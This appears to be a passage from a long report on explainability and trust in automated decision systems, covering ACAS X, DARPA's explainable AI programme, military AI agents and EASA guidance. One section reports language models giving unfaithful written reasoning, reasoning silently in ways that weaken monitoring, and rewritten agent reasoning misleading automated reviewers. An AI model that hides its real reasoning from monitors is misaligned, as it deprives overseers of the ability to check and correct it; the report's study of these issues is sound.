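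Engineers can still read the model, the costs and the method, which are far shorter than the table. They can also plot slices of the table and look for patterns. In a simplified plot, the best command for a climbing aircraft just below an intruder is sometimes to keep climbing through the intruder's altitude, because there is no time left to pass below. Another plot contained a small region in which the system delays its alert when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. This surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. According to the developers, a short wait may show which aircraft will end up higher, so the system avoids a command it would later have to reverse. Such explanations help designers, but they are worked out afterwards, and pilots never see them in flight.

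For the decision to trust a particular command, other kinds of evidence have to do the work:

- **Simulated encounters.** Developers replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS alerts. They added artificial encounters drawn from a statistical model of US airspace, special procedures such as parallel approaches, and unlikely but difficult cases. Experts examined individual encounters and adjusted the system over six rounds. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, reports that the total has since reached billions of virtual flight hours.
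- **Flight tests.** The FAA planned a first test for 2013, in which an aircraft with a prototype would fly preplanned encounters against others. It was meant to check that the logic worked outside the simulator and that crews found the alerts acceptable.
- **A fixed set of commands.** Whatever the table contains, an airline pilot can receive only a few vertical instructions, such as climb, descend or level off.
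- **Formal proofs.** Mathematicians can prove that a manoeuvre avoids a collision under stated assumptions, which no number of simulations can do.

The wording of the commands needs testing too. SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1* describes many cases in which pilots heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" and climbed or descended faster, although the command required them to reduce their vertical speed. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off".

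The proofs depend on their assumptions. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) point out that earlier analyses severely restricted how the intruder could manoeuvre. They treat the encounter as a game between two independent players and prove conditions under which the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The result covers intruders that change course, but it applies to a mathematical model of the encounter, and somebody still has to check that the table picks a safe manoeuvre.

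### Compressing the table into neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can also command turns. Its table became too large for existing aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the original table in simulation. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that they cut the storage required by a factor of 1,000.

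The networks make the system harder to inspect. A computer can check every entry in a table because the number of entries is finite. A network accepts any combination of distances, angles and speeds, and it may give a bad answer for values between the entries it was trained on. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that a wrong command could send the pilot towards the intruder.

Researchers first proved facts about single outputs, for example that a network never advises a turn when the intruder is far away. Such proofs do not rule out a collision, because an encounter involves a series of commands, each of which changes the situation for the next. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore analyses the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. Its method deliberately overestimates the region the aircraft could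 reach, so that no reachable position is left out. If the region contains no collision, the system is safe under the method's assumptions. If it does contain one, the danger may be real or may come from the overestimate.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found encounters in which an aircraft following the prototype's advice collided with an intruder. The prototype consists of 45 small neural networks, which choose between no command and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The researchers worked backwards from collisions to find starting positions that led to them. They found these collisions even with assumptions that favoured the prototype, namely perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight.

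This result concerns a research prototype, not the tables that regulators have approved. It still matters for the wider argument about testing, because simulations had suggested that such networks were as good as the table they replaced.

### Is tested reliability enough?

Two philosophers have argued that evidence of reliability generally matters more than explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Medical theories about why a treatment works have often been wrong, so a convincing explanation may be a worse guide than a well-run trial. He argues that when causal knowledge is incomplete, producing good results and verifying them can matter more than explaining them.

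Scott Robbins, in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on whether a machine made it. He adds that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that such a person could write those considerations into ordinary rules instead of using an opaque system. In *AI and the Path to Envelopment* (2019), he proposes confining opaque machines to settings in which they can do their job without harming anyone. This requires knowing a machine's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries, but not its reasoning.

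ACAS X is a good example of such confinement. Bianco (2026), in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, emphasises that it acts only as a last resort, commands only avoidance manoeuvres and hands back control when the conflict ends. It also has a known limitation, as it cannot detect aircraft without suitable transponders. But it is a counterexample to Robbins's claim about ordinary rules. Its designers knew which considerations mattered and wrote them down as costs. Their predecessors had tried for decades to turn similar considerations into rules, but the optimised table did better because people cannot work out by hand what the considerations imply in millions of situations.

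The obvious objection to both philosophers is that reliability in tests says little about conditions that the tests left out. ACAS X and its relatives have run into this several times:

| What differed | What happened |
|---|---|
| A crew at Überlingen disobeyed TCAS | TCAS did not reverse its command to the other aircraft |
| The ACAS X model left out parallel approaches | ACAS X issued over a third more alerts there than TCAS |
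| European testers tried a standard ACAS Xa unit on their own traffic | They found several deficiencies, which developers then corrected |
| Verifiers searched for collisions that simulations had not produced | They found some in the neural prototype |

The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that pilots needed explanations. A reason attached to a single command would not have revealed the problem in any of these cases; wider testing, formal analysis or an accident did. Knowing the system's assumptions did help. The developers could immediately explain the extra alerts on parallel approaches because they knew they had not modelled such approaches. London therefore seems largely right about ACAS X, as long as designers and certifiers can see what the model assumes. That is a form of transparency, but it is meant for people on the ground who have months to use it.

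His medical comparison is limited because a doctor can watch how a patient responds to a drug and stop the treatment, while a pilot gets one attempt and cannot tell whether the encounter resembles those in the tests. Near collisions are so rare that a weakness in the system may stay hidden through years of service.

### Why pilots obey at once

Taking time to consider an explanation in the cockpit would reduce vertical separation. Suppose a pilot in level flight receives "Climb, climb" 25 seconds before she would meet an intruder at her own altitude. If she responds after 5 seconds, accelerates at a quarter of g and climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, she will pass about 460 feet above the intruder. If she spends another 10 seconds reading and judging an explanation, she will pass only about 210 feet above it. The FAA slides give TCAS's target separation as 300 to 700 feet.

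Following the system's commands also matters because the other crew depend on it. When both aircraft have the system, each command is based on the assumption that the other pilot will follow hers. According to EASA's training guidance, a pilot who does not respond leaves the other aircraft worse protected than if her own aircraft had no system. Pilots therefore learn how the system works and what triggers it beforehand in the classroom, where there is time for explanation. In the simulator, they see what happens when they respond late or in the wrong direction.

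Patriot crews also learned to react fast and trust their system, and Hawley blamed that training for much of what went wrong in 2003. The main difference is how much harm a false alarm can do. A pilot who obeys a needless command moves a few hundred feet and annoys a controller, or at worst creates a new conflict with a third aircraft, whereas a Patriot crew that obeyed one killed people. Immediate obedience is reasonable when following bad advice usually does little harm and ignoring good advice may be fatal. Without that difference in harm, the short time available would be a reason to keep the system out of the decision.

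The pilot has little control over whether an advisory is right, because she has the authority to refuse it but no time to judge it. Her part in carrying it out may also shrink. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* notes that pilots often do not respond exactly as TCAS II is designed for, and examines letting the aircraft respond automatically. Most of the control lies with the people who set the costs, test the table and monitor it in service. They can correct the table by loading a new one, without rewriting the software.

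Some transparency during the encounter is still useful to the air traffic controller. At Überlingen, the controller could not see that TCAS had issued commands. According to EASA, more than 12 European air navigation services now show TCAS advisories on controllers' screens. This should help controllers avoid contradicting them.

### Where ACAS X is in use

EASA reported in 2023 that no fleet yet carried ACAS Xa. In *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024), it concluded that the improvement over TCAS II was not proven well enough to justify making airlines switch, and that the benefits were mostly operational. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) then allowed airliners in European airspace to carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS II version 7.1. FlightGlobal reported that the regulation took effect on 10 March 2025. Another variant, ACAS Xo, has modes that might reduce needless alerts on parallel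 approaches, but EASA has not assessed it for Europe.

In May 2026, Bianco wrote that ACAS Xa was replacing TCAS II on commercial aircraft as airlines renewed their avionics. He wrote that it had been in operation "for years", which is hard to reconcile with EASA's statement. He also wrote that onboard versions use neural networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published three months later, describes the open-source networks it studied as proofs of concept.

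According to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA issued equipment standards for uncrewed aircraft in February 2026 that include radar functions designed to support ACAS Xu. Another version, ACAS Xr, is for helicopters. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* describes an MIT simulation of the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington. Of the systems and procedures the researchers tried, only ACAS Xr consistently avoided the collision. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single encounter whose outcome the researchers already knew.

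## DARPA's explainable AI programme and the accuracy question

The engineers behind ACAS X replaced rules that people could read with a table that performed better. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) suspected that builders of learning systems generally face the same trade-off, and from 2017 to 2021 it ran a research programme on explainable AI to reduce it. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha, who helped to run the programme, describe "an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. Deep neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting a huge set of numbers, are often the most accurate models and the hardest to explain. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, are the easiest to explain and, on this view, the least accurate. If that is generally true, an armed force that insists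 on systems its operators can understand has to accept more mistakes.

### What the teams built

In a briefing for bidders titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) outlined work on explainable models, the interfaces that present explanations and the psychology of explanation. DARPA then funded 11 teams to build systems and a twelfth to study what makes an explanation good.

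The teams worked on two kinds of task. In data analysis, a system searches large amounts of video, images and text and flags items for an intelligence analyst, who has to reject false alarms and decide what to report. In autonomy, an operator sends simulated vehicles on a series of missions. After each mission, the system explains its behaviour in a review, and the operator decides which jobs to give it next. As DARPA framed them, neither task requires the user to act within seconds. The programme mostly tested whether explanations help people decide how far to rely on a system, which is easier than stopping it in time.

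DARPA grouped the teams' methods under three strategies:

| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a neural network from the inside | A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output, or researchers attach concepts to individual neurons | Raytheon BBN's system could label an object a bicycle "because it has two wheels and handlebars" |
| Build a stand-in | A simple model learns to imitate the opaque one, and people read the simple model | Texas A&M University trained shallow models to mimic deep ones |
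| Build a readable model | Designers restrict the model to a structure that people can follow | The University of Texas at Dallas used decision trees and related logical models |

The decision tree that listed reasons for TAPAS's ground delays was a stand-in of this kind. Another team, Charles River Analytics, went beyond watching a model's outputs by systematically adding and removing concepts that people recognise and recording how a pedestrian detector responded.

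### How DARPA measured the benefit

The Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated the programme, had the teams test people under four conditions. In three, users worked with the new system and received full, partial or no explanations. In the fourth, a control group used the best conventional system, which offered no explanations.

The control condition was meant to reveal any accuracy that a team had given up. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts make the right decision 80 per cent of the time with the conventional system, 76 per cent with the new system when its explanations are hidden, and 83 per cent when they are visible. The explanations add 7 percentage points, but 4 of those only make up for the weaker model. Without the control group, a team would report a gain of 7 points instead of 3.

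The evaluators also separated four measures that people tend to lump together: how satisfied users said they were, whether they could predict what the system would do in new situations, how well they performed the task, and whether they relied on the system at the right times.

### When explanations helped

SRI International's first studies indicated that showing people the visual evidence for an answer, with a written justification, substantially improved their performance. In early work at Rutgers University, people reasoned more accurately about how a model classified unfamiliar images after seeing a few well-chosen examples. Gunning and Aha give no figures for either result.

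The programme's retrospective, which Gunning and three colleagues published in 2021, reported mixed results. Users generally preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need the help, and the effort of interpreting them could cancel the benefit. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. No type of explanation suited everyone. Oregon State University's team, for example, tried four arrangements of heat maps and displays of the rewards an agent expected, and found that none was clearly best.

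Supporters of transparency would hope for this result about wrong answers, but it seems to conflict with the Western Australian experiments, in which seeing more of the Recommender's reasoning did not reliably help people reject bad advice. The findings may still be compatible. DARPA's teams counted several kinds of benefit, including a better idea of how the system works, and understanding a mistake in a review is easier than rejecting a plausible plan within half a minute.

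Outside the programme, a meta-analysis covering 7,706 participants suggests that adding an explanation to an AI's advice brings little benefit on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching research papers with reviewers. Most participants who saw text highlighted by popular explanation methods thought the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions. These results support DARPA's decision to score performance separately from satisfaction.

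### Whether readable models are less accurate

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes the programme's premise that accuracy falls as explainability rises. DARPA had illustrated this premise with a graph, which Rudin calls "fictional" because it isn't based on data and its axes have no units. Gunning and Aha themselves call the graph "notional".

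Her main argument is that complicated models are often no more accurate than readable ones on structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as a person's age. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, in which the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The researchers improved accuracy much more by reading the results, noticing errors in the data and correcting them before the next round. Their most accurate models were simple ones.

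Her other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. It uses more than 130 factors. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well. The long questionnaire also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries independently, about 73 per cent of questionnaires will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

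These examples are good evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability, though they may favour readable models somewhat. Future arrests depend largely on events that no questionnaire records, so making a model more complex can add little accuracy. The argument is also weaker for images and raw sensor signals, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and a model has to learn which combinations of pixels make up a wheel or a face. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks designers can build some readability into these networks without losing accuracy.

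Many supervised systems contain both kinds of problem. A self-driving car has to turn camera and lidar data into labelled objects, which probably requires an opaque model. It then has to predict where each object will go and decide whether to brake, which may not require one. In Tempe, several of the most serious faults were in this later stage. For example, the software discarded Herzberg's tracking history and withheld the brakes for a second. Engineers could have read the rules behind these faults, and making the image classifier explainable would not have corrected them.

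ACAS X is a harder case for Rudin because its inputs are a few meaningful numbers and its table still outperformed readable rules. She could reply that people wrote those rules by hand, and that a computer might find a short, readable set that performs as well as the table, though nobody seems to have shown that a computer could.

Rudin would require anyone who uses a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives to prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this proposal. Strictly, nobody can prove that such a model doesn't exist. But buyers could require developers to build the best readable model they can and report how it compares, which would replace a general premise with a measurement for each task.

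### A reason that fits the output but not the computation

Rudin also objects to heat maps and stand-ins themselves, because they may match a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons for them. A small invented example shows how this can happen. A coastal patrol uses a model that flags a vessel whenever its identification transponder is off. The patrol cannot see this rule. It has the model's outputs for 100 vessels:

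| | Transponder off, flagged | Transponder on, not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Small vessels | 38 | 2 |
| Large vessels | 2 | 58 |

An engineer who has only the vessels' sizes builds a stand-in for the model with the rule "flag small vessels". It agrees with the model on 96 of the 100 vessels. The operator's display then gives "small vessel" as the reason for most flags, although the model never uses size.

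The error matters when conditions change. Suppose the patrol moves to a harbour where every small boat has a working transponder and ten large ships have switched theirs off. The model flags the ten ships and none of the boats, which is the opposite of what the operator expects. The explanation could also mislead her about a single vessel. If the model flags a friendly boat with a broken transponder, "small vessel" gives her no reason to check the transponder. The friendly Tornado that the Patriot crew shot down had a similar equipment fault.

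An experiment would expose the false reason, because the flag stays when the engineer changes only a vessel's size and disappears when she changes only its transponder. But to run this test, she has to think of the transponder, which was missing from her data.

Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the tool with a simple model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may use only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. The distinction affects what somebody would have to change to correct the tool's results, though it does not settle whether those results are fair.

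Heat maps have a different weakness. They show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. Rudin reproduces two nearly identical maps for a photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute. A developer who displays only the map for the correct label can make a poor explanation look convincing.

She concludes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", since an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model. This goes too far, because an explanation can leave things out without misstating anything. In the patrol example, "transponder off" would be a true and useful reason even if the model also gave some weight to speed. The danger is an explanation that names the wrong factor, which can happen even when the explanation usually agrees with the model's outputs.

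### Four costs behind one word

People who describe a trade-off between performance and explainability may mean that explainability lowers accuracy, slows operation, adds work for the user, or reveals information that helps an adversary. The evidence for these effects is uneven.

Interpretable models are probably less accurate than opaque ones on images and language, but they are often just as accurate on structured data. Engineers can also explain an opaque model afterwards with a heat map or a simpler model that approximates it. This doesn't change the original model's accuracy, but it may give the user a false reason for the model's output.

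There is little measured evidence that explainable systems run more slowly. Readable models can be very quick, since a model with three rules takes less computing than a large network. Checking a system while it runs does take time, and one expert consulted for a 2026 paper on testing military AI said engineers have to balance the speed of such checks against their accuracy and cost. The evidence about the time people need is better but mixed. Ship navigators took longer when they saw the system's reasoning, while the Western Australian students decided faster.

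Researchers have most often measured users' workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues' review mostly found no added workload, whereas DARPA's retrospective warned that interpreting explanations could hurt performance. Workload seems to depend mainly on how much information designers show and where they put it.

The fourth drawback, that explanations can help an adversary, is supported mostly by argument. A smuggler who learns that the patrol's model depends on transponders can leave his on. DARPA's psychologists wanted users to explore how images can fool a neural network, which an enemy would also want to know. Rudin discusses secrecy too, but her concern is that companies hide simple models to protect their profits. It is unclear how much explanations help an adversary in practice. An armed force can also reduce the risk by showing the model's reasons only to its own operators, although an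 enemy may capture the equipment.

### Language models as advisers to commanders

When DARPA's programme began, its managers expected that learning systems would be "unable to explain their decisions and actions to human users". Language models can now easily produce a fluent reason for almost any recommendation, and armed forces are adopting them quickly. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, puts GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for such tools, at 1.5 million users.

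Some newer systems are agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) report in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the US Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. The same month, Tucker (2026) reported on such a tool in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. By September, critics at a hearing in Washington had warned that people might not be able to check targets at that pace, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

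Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices, mainly from Western militaries, and interviewed a dozen experts. They found that established methods assume, among other things, that an operator meets the usual conditions for control, such as understanding, authority and time. Agents weaken each of these conditions because their memory changes what they do from week to week, they delegate work to other agents, and they make more decisions than a person can examine. The researchers also note that an explanation alone is often insufficient and can increase over-reliance, especially when it is hard to understand or merely makes the advice seem more plausible.

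In one of the paper's scenarios, a system continually proposes new tasks for military units. It makes the most proposals when the fighting is most intense, which is when the officer reviewing them has the least time for each. If she approves 99 per cent of them, the system may be very good or she may have stopped checking, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which. Richard and colleagues therefore suggest recording which proposals officers reject and why. These conclusions are inferences from the properties of agents and older research on automation. The paper reports no tests of a fielded system and leaves how to measure supervision to later work.

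### Whether written reasons reflect the computation

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Faithfulness matters more than fluency to an officer who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust a recommendation.

In several experiments, models have given unfaithful reasons for their answers. Researchers put a hint about the answer into a question, pick out the cases in which the model uses it, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which models trained for reasoning mentioned such hints less than 20 per cent of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the internal computation of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases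 in which the model wrote a plausible argument for an answer it had been given, although it had not reached the answer that way. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old model, but the result shows that readers cannot tell from the text alone whether a model's reasons are faithful.

Jia and Mu tested whether written reasoning has any effect on the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the reasoning steers the answer, the altered step should often lead to a wrong one. The main results are for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model:

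| Type of question | Correct answers before any change | Wrong answers after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and specialist knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model nearly always reached the right answer on the easy mathematics despite the altered step, and by the researchers' count it ignored that step without mentioning it 94.5 per cent of the time. The written steps therefore had largely no effect on those answers, but they mattered more on harder questions. The comparison in the table is not entirely fair, because the researchers altered numbers in the mathematics and inserted false statements elsewhere. But when they altered numbers in harder arithmetic, 64.5 per cent of the answers were wrong, so difficulty seems to be the main cause. The experiment covers only small models, and written reasoning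 that affects an answer may still omit other influences on it.

Jia and Mu are pessimistic about monitoring a model by reading its reasoning. On easy tasks the text reveals little, and on hard tasks an error spreads before a monitor can intervene. The second concern seems overstated for advice to a commander, because a staff officer with enough time can read the reasoning before anyone acts on it. Military plans are also more like the hard tasks than the easy ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, though a model may also keep writing long after it has reached an answer.

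However, stronger models need to write down less. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models which are better at predicting text also reason better without writing. They expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. DARPA's premise describes this trend rather well, although it fails as a general law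 about structured data.

Officers can test a stated reason without seeing inside the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a method that changes the factor the model called decisive and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose a model recommends sending supplies by the southern road because a bridge in the north is down. The staff ask again with the bridge intact. If the recommendation stays the same, the bridge was probably not decisive, though a second reason may have been sufficient by itself. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the staff would need to repeat both versions several times. This is much more feasible when planning a day ahead than when targets arrive within seconds.

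Automated reviewers could do some of this reading faster, but the same prose can mislead them. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewrote an agent's reasoning and left its actions unchanged. This raised the false-positive rate of the language models judging the agent by up to 90 per cent.

It may be more useful to show officers where a recommendation's facts came from. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a naval task group's picture of the surrounding sea across changes of watch. It passes on its own inferences along with observations, and the relieving officer cannot tell them apart. Richard and colleagues describe tools that record the source and time of every input an agent receives. If her display showed this record, the officer could see that a "hostile submarine" was an inference from a six-hour-old sonar report, and ask for a fresh one.

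## European aviation rules that require explanations

A company that wants to put AI in an airliner has to satisfy a regulator, whereas DARPA's teams could largely decide what to explain. In March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published probably the most detailed list of explanations that any regulator has asked for, in the second issue of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*.

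The concept paper is guidance, not law. But according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already applying its earlier papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for approving a particular product. In November 2025, EASA took its first step towards formal rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Its terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name the 2024 concept paper as the basis.

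### Levels of authority

EASA sorts AI systems by how the person and the machine divide the work. The examples in the table are its own.

| Level | The person's role | Example | Explanation needed during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Works as before, with better information | Highlighting nearby traffic for a pilot | Nothing beyond existing design rules |
| 1B | Decides, with advice from the AI | Proposing a diversion or a route | Enough to support the decision |
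| 2A | Cooperates with an AI that has fixed tasks | Setting up the aircraft for landing | Feedback on what the AI decides and does |
| 2B | Shares the job and negotiates over it | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to argue towards a common goal |
| 3A | Does not watch all the time, but can override | One person managing several drones from the ground | Enough to override when necessary |
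| 3B | None | A fully autonomous flight | None |

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions.

EASA reasons that as machines make more decisions, pilots and controllers become less aware of the logic behind them. They may then work with the machine less efficiently and stop trusting it. This argument is mostly about trust, which differs from control because a pilot can trust a machine and still miss its mistakes. Some of EASA's detailed requirements address control, though.

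### Explanations for engineers and investigators

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. "Development and post-ops" explainability is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. Operational explainability is for end users, such as pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers, while they use the system. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) distinguishes three kinds by separating developers from the people who govern and maintain a system in service.

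For engineers and investigators, EASA asks the applicant, usually the company seeking approval, to do the following:

1. List everyone besides the end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expected expertise.
2. Specify what each group needs. The explanations should at least help people to link outputs to inputs, find remaining bias in the model and check that it does nothing unintended.
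3. Document the methods that will provide these explanations.
4. Design the system to indicate how confident it is in each output.
5. Make it monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within the limits for which the applicant has shown that it works.
6. Record enough data to explain afterwards what the system and its user did.

The recordings let airlines check how safely their crews use the system, manufacturers see whether conditions in service have drifted from what they assumed, and investigators reconstruct accidents. For accidents, the data should show the order of inputs and outputs and any breakdown in communication between the person and the machine. That may require voice recordings or images of what the pilot did. On an aircraft, the memory that holds the recordings has to survive a crash.

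EASA expects the amount of this work to depend mainly on how critical the system is to safety, whereas the need for operational explanations depends on the system's level. It also regards explainability as "impractical" without learning assurance, its term for checks on the data, the training process and the finished model, so explanations supplement testing rather than replace it.

### What a diversion assistant would have to explain

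Suppose a passenger falls seriously ill in flight and a Level 1B assistant proposes an airport to divert to. EASA's demands for operational explanations would apply roughly as follows:

| | What EASA asks for | For the diversion assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Enough for the user to judge whether the advice is appropriate | Flying time, distance to a hospital, weather, fuel and any weight given to the airline's costs |
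| Form | Clear and unambiguous | "33 minutes' flying", not a score of 0.87 |
| Detail | Suited to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and her trust in the system | One line in an emergency, a full comparison in calm cruise |
| Timing | Suited to how urgent the situation is, with more on request | Main reasons with the proposal, the rest one touch away |
| Validity | The applicant should ensure it | The stated reason really determined the choice |
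| Limits | A timely warning of unsafe operating conditions, and training in what to do | A message that the weather data are missing, and a procedure for choosing without the assistant |

EASA suggests that an explanation might include the system's goal, the steps or weights behind its conclusion, the trade-offs it made between safety and cost, and the assumptions behind its training. EASA also stresses the sources of the data. Two pilots who take the weather from different sources may be working with different values, so they need to know which source the system used.

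Training also counts as a form of explanation. A pilot who has learned how the assistant generally works can often infer why it chose an airport without reading anything. EASA calls this "latent explainability". During the flight, the system should tell the crew before it takes an action that affects the operation. For example, a system that could lower the landing gear should inform the crew first, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft performs.

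The guidance is less clear about emergencies. EASA expects users to need concise explanations when time is critical in one passage, but says in another that they would neither need nor benefit from a real-time explanation. Both may be right, since a pilot can read a line of text with two minutes to act but not with five seconds. The applicant would have to decide which case to design for.

Companies are already working on AI assistants for flight crews. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, which Kairós Aeroespacial designed to help crews compare options and identify uncertainty. EASA picked it as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition for AI systems. According to Kairós, the crew can trace the software's reasoning and the pilot still makes the decision.

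### The problem of validity

EASA devotes one sentence to the validity of operational explanations and suggests no way of demonstrating it. An example with invented figures shows why this is a serious gap. An assistant adds the flying time to each airport and the drive from there to hospital, in minutes, and selects the airport with the lower total. The airline has also configured it to subtract 10 from the total for any airport where the airline has its own ground staff.

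| | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|
| Flying time | 25 | 33 |
| Drive to hospital | 20 | 15 |
| Airline has its own staff | 0 | −10 |
| Total | 45 | 38 |

The assistant proposes B and gives the reason as "shorter drive to hospital". The drive is shorter, but the airline's preference decided the choice. Without that preference, A would win by 45 to 48. If the drive took 20 minutes from both airports, B would still win by 43 to 45. The patient would reach hospital three minutes sooner through A, but the captain cannot learn this from the explanation.

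Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) currently gives certifiers no agreed way to detect an explanation that is clear, short and prompt but wrong. A certifier could expose such an explanation by changing one factor at a time, but EASA does not ask for this test. The methods it lists for explaining individual outputs to engineers include saliency maps (heat maps) and local approximation (stand-in models), both of which Rudin criticises. EASA allows applicants to use the same methods for end users. It calls the list illustrative and expects research to improve it.

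### How well the evidence supports the demands

EASA justifies its demands mostly by argument, and it describes its work on how explanation relates to trust as preliminary. The accidents and experiments described earlier support some demands better than others:

| Demand | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record data for investigators | Strong. Recorded data let investigators reconstruct the Tempe crash almost moment by moment |
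| Explain the system in training | Fairly good. It helped in one experiment, and knowing when MCAS operated might have saved Lion Air 610 |
| Keep explanations short when time is critical | Fairly good. Navigators took longer when they saw a system's reasoning, and controllers preferred less detail |
| Give reasons that let users judge advice | Mixed. Students accepted more good advice but did not reliably reject more bad advice |
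| Indicate confidence | Mixed. It reduced automation bias among pilots in one study, but made no overall difference to students |
| Let users choose the level of detail | Weak. Students who chose did no better than with a fixed, detailed display |

The link between detail and trust is the most doubtful part of the guidance. EASA writes that users who trust a system might accept less detail, while those with low trust might ask for more to build it. This may accurately describe what people want, but a system designed this way would give the least information to the people most likely to accept a mistake. Gegoff and colleagues found this tendency to accept mistakes among users of the more reliable system. Designers who want pilots to catch errors would do better to draw attention to facts that could prove the advice wrong, such as the age of a weather report.

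### Machines that argue with the pilot

At Level 2B, EASA also wants a collaborating system to detect when a pilot's plan is not the best one and propose a better one, with reasons. When time is critical, the system should detect poor decisions and alert the pilot. It might recognise a hurried decision partly from the stress in the pilot's voice. The pilot may reject the system's proposals, and the system has to act on the rejection.

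This could be valuable, since people under stress tend to fix on one solution and overlook others. When something breaks, EASA also wants the system to share a diagnosis covering the root cause, a way to resolve the problem and the likely consequences. The 737 MAX crews had no such diagnosis. But a system that argues well may persuade a tired pilot to abandon a sound plan, so the validity of its arguments matters even more at this level than for a system that only gives advice.

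### The proposal of 2025 and the reactions to it

EASA's NPA 2025-07 covers Level 1 and 2 systems that learn from data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, EASA describes operational explainability and human-centred design as key to letting operators understand a system's limits and step in safely.

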